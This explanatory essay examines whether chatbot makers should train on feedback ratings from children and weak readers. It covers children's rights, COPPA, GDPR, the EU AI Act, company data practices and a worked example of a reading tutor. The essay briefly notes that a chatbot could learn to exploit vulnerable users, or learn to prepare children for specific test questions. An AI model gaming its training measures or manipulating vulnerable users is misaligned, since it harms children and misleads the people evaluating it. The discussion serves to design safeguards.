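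The case for keeping children's feedback rests partly on their right to be heard. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on all matters that affect them. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* applies this to technology by calling on governments to ensure that digital service providers engage with children and consider their views when developing products. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, lists including children and protecting their data among its ten requirements.

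None of this requires a company to train on thumbs-up ratings. The Committee also warns that children's participation should not lead to undue monitoring or data collection. It notes that children's competence develops unevenly across skills, which fits the experiments on children as raters. A nine-year-old's opinion should count fully on whether she could follow an explanation, but very little on whether a medical answer is accurate.

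A thumbs button is also a poor way to hear children, because they can't tell what question they are answering or what will happen as a result. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries for its general comment, and UNICEF drew on a study with children and caregivers in 12 countries for its latest guidance. A company could ask groups of children what they want from a chatbot, then tell them what it changed. Such groups are small, though, and may attract confident children whom the product already serves well. A short question inside the product could reach others, but the company should keep in mind that most users won't answer.

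Article 12 doesn't cover adults with low literacy, but adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves than children do. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, even if it is meant to help. Experts would do something similar if they ignored how an adult wanted a chatbot to speak to her.

Excluding whole groups of adults would also target the wrong people, because education and other demographics poorly predict who tends to agree regardless of content or rates inconsistently. A company would have to guess who reads with difficulty, and would discard ratings from many people who can judge quality well.

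Excluding certain judgements makes more sense than excluding certain people. If raters can't check whether an answer is accurate, their accuracy ratings shouldn't be used to train a shared model, even if they have doctorates. But the company should still want to know when a child or a weak reader finds an answer confusing.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires operators of online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing personal information from children under 13. It applies to operators of services aimed at these children and to other operators who know they are collecting such information.

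The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission states that disclosing it to train or develop AI is not integral. Companies can't make a child's access to the service depend on this consent or trick parents into giving it. They had to comply with most of the 2025 changes to the rule by 22 April 2026.

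The separate consent covers disclosure to third parties. A company that trains its own model still needs a parent's consent to collect and use the data, but the amendment does not appear to require a second consent for the training. COPPA also does not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17.

The rule regulates how companies obtain and share data more than what they train models to do with it. The Commission had proposed limiting one exception to parental consent, so that companies could not use it to encourage children to use a service more. It dropped the proposal, partly because of conflict with the underlying law and concerns about free speech, but said it remained deeply concerned about techniques that prolong children's time online.

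The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no special rule for ratings, so a company needs one of the general legal grounds for using personal data. If an online service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for children under 16, though countries can lower that age to 13. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", but it must weigh them against the user's rights, especially when the user is a child. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training AI models.

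The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, including data that online services collected from them as children on the basis of consent. A company can easily delete a rating from its records, but removing the rating's effect on a trained reward model is much harder, which is a reason to be careful about training on it.

The EU's AI Act may be more relevant to manipulation. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's purpose or only its effect, so a company might break the law if its chatbot learned to target vulnerable users without anyone intending it.

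### What companies say they do

OpenAI allows some training on teenagers' conversations. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can choose whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed this setting as off by default. By late October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as on by default, as does Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. Parents can turn it off, but the teenager can end their control at any time by unlinking the accounts.

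OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if users who have opted out of training give a thumbs up or down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. It does not specify whether this applies when a parent has turned off training for a teenager. If it does, a single thumbs up from the teenager could override the parent's choice for that conversation.

Google (2026) says that it may use people's data to improve Gemini models, depending on their settings. But when it announced that children under 13 could use its Gemini chatbot through accounts that their parents supervise, it said it would not train its models on the children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link*. Google does not offer the "Keep Activity" setting to this age group.

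Anthropic said in December 2025 that users of its Claude app must be at least 18 and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. When someone rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy but makes uncritical ratings harder to correct. Unless another identifier links a person's ratings, the company can't weight them by that person's reliability. It also can't remove the ratings of a user who later turns out to be a child.

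Meta said in 2025 that it would not train on public data from the accounts of EU users under 18. That commitment covers only public data in the EU, so it does not show how Meta treats hearts from teenagers elsewhere.

A company has to know which users are children before it can treat their ratings differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the user's stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for minors, and adults who are misclassified can prove their age with a selfie. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users who appear to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

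Age prediction could remove most children's ratings from training, but it would work least well on prompts rated mostly by children, where it matters most. Suppose children leave 5% of all ratings, and the company discards every rating from an account that its classifier marks as a child's. If the classifier catches 90% of children's ratings and wrongly marks 5% of adults', the children's share falls to about 0.6%, though slightly more than half of the discarded ratings would have come from adults. On prompts where children left 97% of the ratings, they would still account for 77% after filtering.

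A separate version for teenagers can make it easier for the reward model to learn their shared biases, if the reward model's input shows which version each conversation came from. But the company could also use a different reward for that version, for example one based on accuracy and how much users learn, without approval.

### A reading tutor for nine-year-olds

This question is easier to answer in education than in most other uses of a chatbot, because a company can measure whether its product worked. In a reading app, for example, a nine-year-old might read a story aloud and tap on words she doesn't know. A language model explains them, and the company wants to improve the explanations.

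After an explanation, the app asks the child, "Did you understand?" and offers "yes" and "not yet". She should practise first on one simple explanation and one full of technical terms, so that she learns she is allowed to say "not yet". The app can tell her that saying "not yet" helps it explain the word another way. It should not repeat the question, which she might take as a hint to change her answer, or ask her whether the explanation was correct.

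Teachers check whether the explanations are correct. Because the stories don't change, teachers can check explanations of the most commonly tapped words in advance and a random sample of the rest. A short test then shows whether the child can use the word in a new sentence. A week later, she meets the same word in a different story and answers a question that depends on it.

Suppose the company randomly assigns children to one of two kinds of explanation. The first simply gives the meaning. The second asks the child to guess the meaning from the story before explaining it. Teachers have approved both, and the company gets these results, which are made up for illustration:

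| | Gives the meaning | Asks for a guess first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children who said they understood | 90% | 75% |
| Correct a week later, among those who said they understood | 52% | 68% |
| Correct a week later, among those who said "not yet" | 32% | 36% |
| Correct a week later, all children | 50% | 60% |

If the company trained on the children's answers, it would choose the first kind of explanation, although children learned more from the second. The Harvard physics students misjudged their own learning in the same way.

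The children's answers are still informative, because with either kind of explanation, those who said they understood did much better a week later than those who said "not yet". They are therefore useful for deciding whether a child needs another explanation now, but not for deciding which kind of explanation is better. The app can act on every "not yet" immediately, and staff can look at words that confuse many children. For training, the company would prefer explanations that teachers had approved and led to better results a week later.

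The later test also checks the teachers' judgment. They might approve an accurate dictionary definition that few nine-year-olds can use, and poor results a week later would reveal this. But the test can't replace the teachers, because a child who learns that "reluctant" means "sad" may still answer some questions correctly.

Later learning is a slow and noisy measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, the company would need nearly 400 children in each group. It would also have to follow up children who stopped using the app, because if guessing frustrates weak readers and they leave, the remaining children will make that method look better than it is. If the model trains on test results, it could learn to prepare children for particular questions, so the questions should come from stories and tests that the model never sees.

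The company would also need to be careful with the children's data. COPPA's exception for voice recordings lets an app collect a child's voice without parental consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the recording only to respond to a request. The app must then delete the recording immediately, so keeping recordings to train a model would require consent. If the language model belongs to another company, sending it the child's question is part of providing the service, but letting that company train on the question would require a parent's separate consent.

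The rules are less clear when a school provides the app. The Federal Trade Commission proposed new rules on when schools can authorise data collection for parents, but did not finalise them because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own privacy regulations. The Commission's existing guidance lets schools consent for parents when the data are used only for an educational purpose. Improving the tutor's explanations for those pupils might qualify, but training a general-purpose chatbot on their reading sessions would be much harder to justify.
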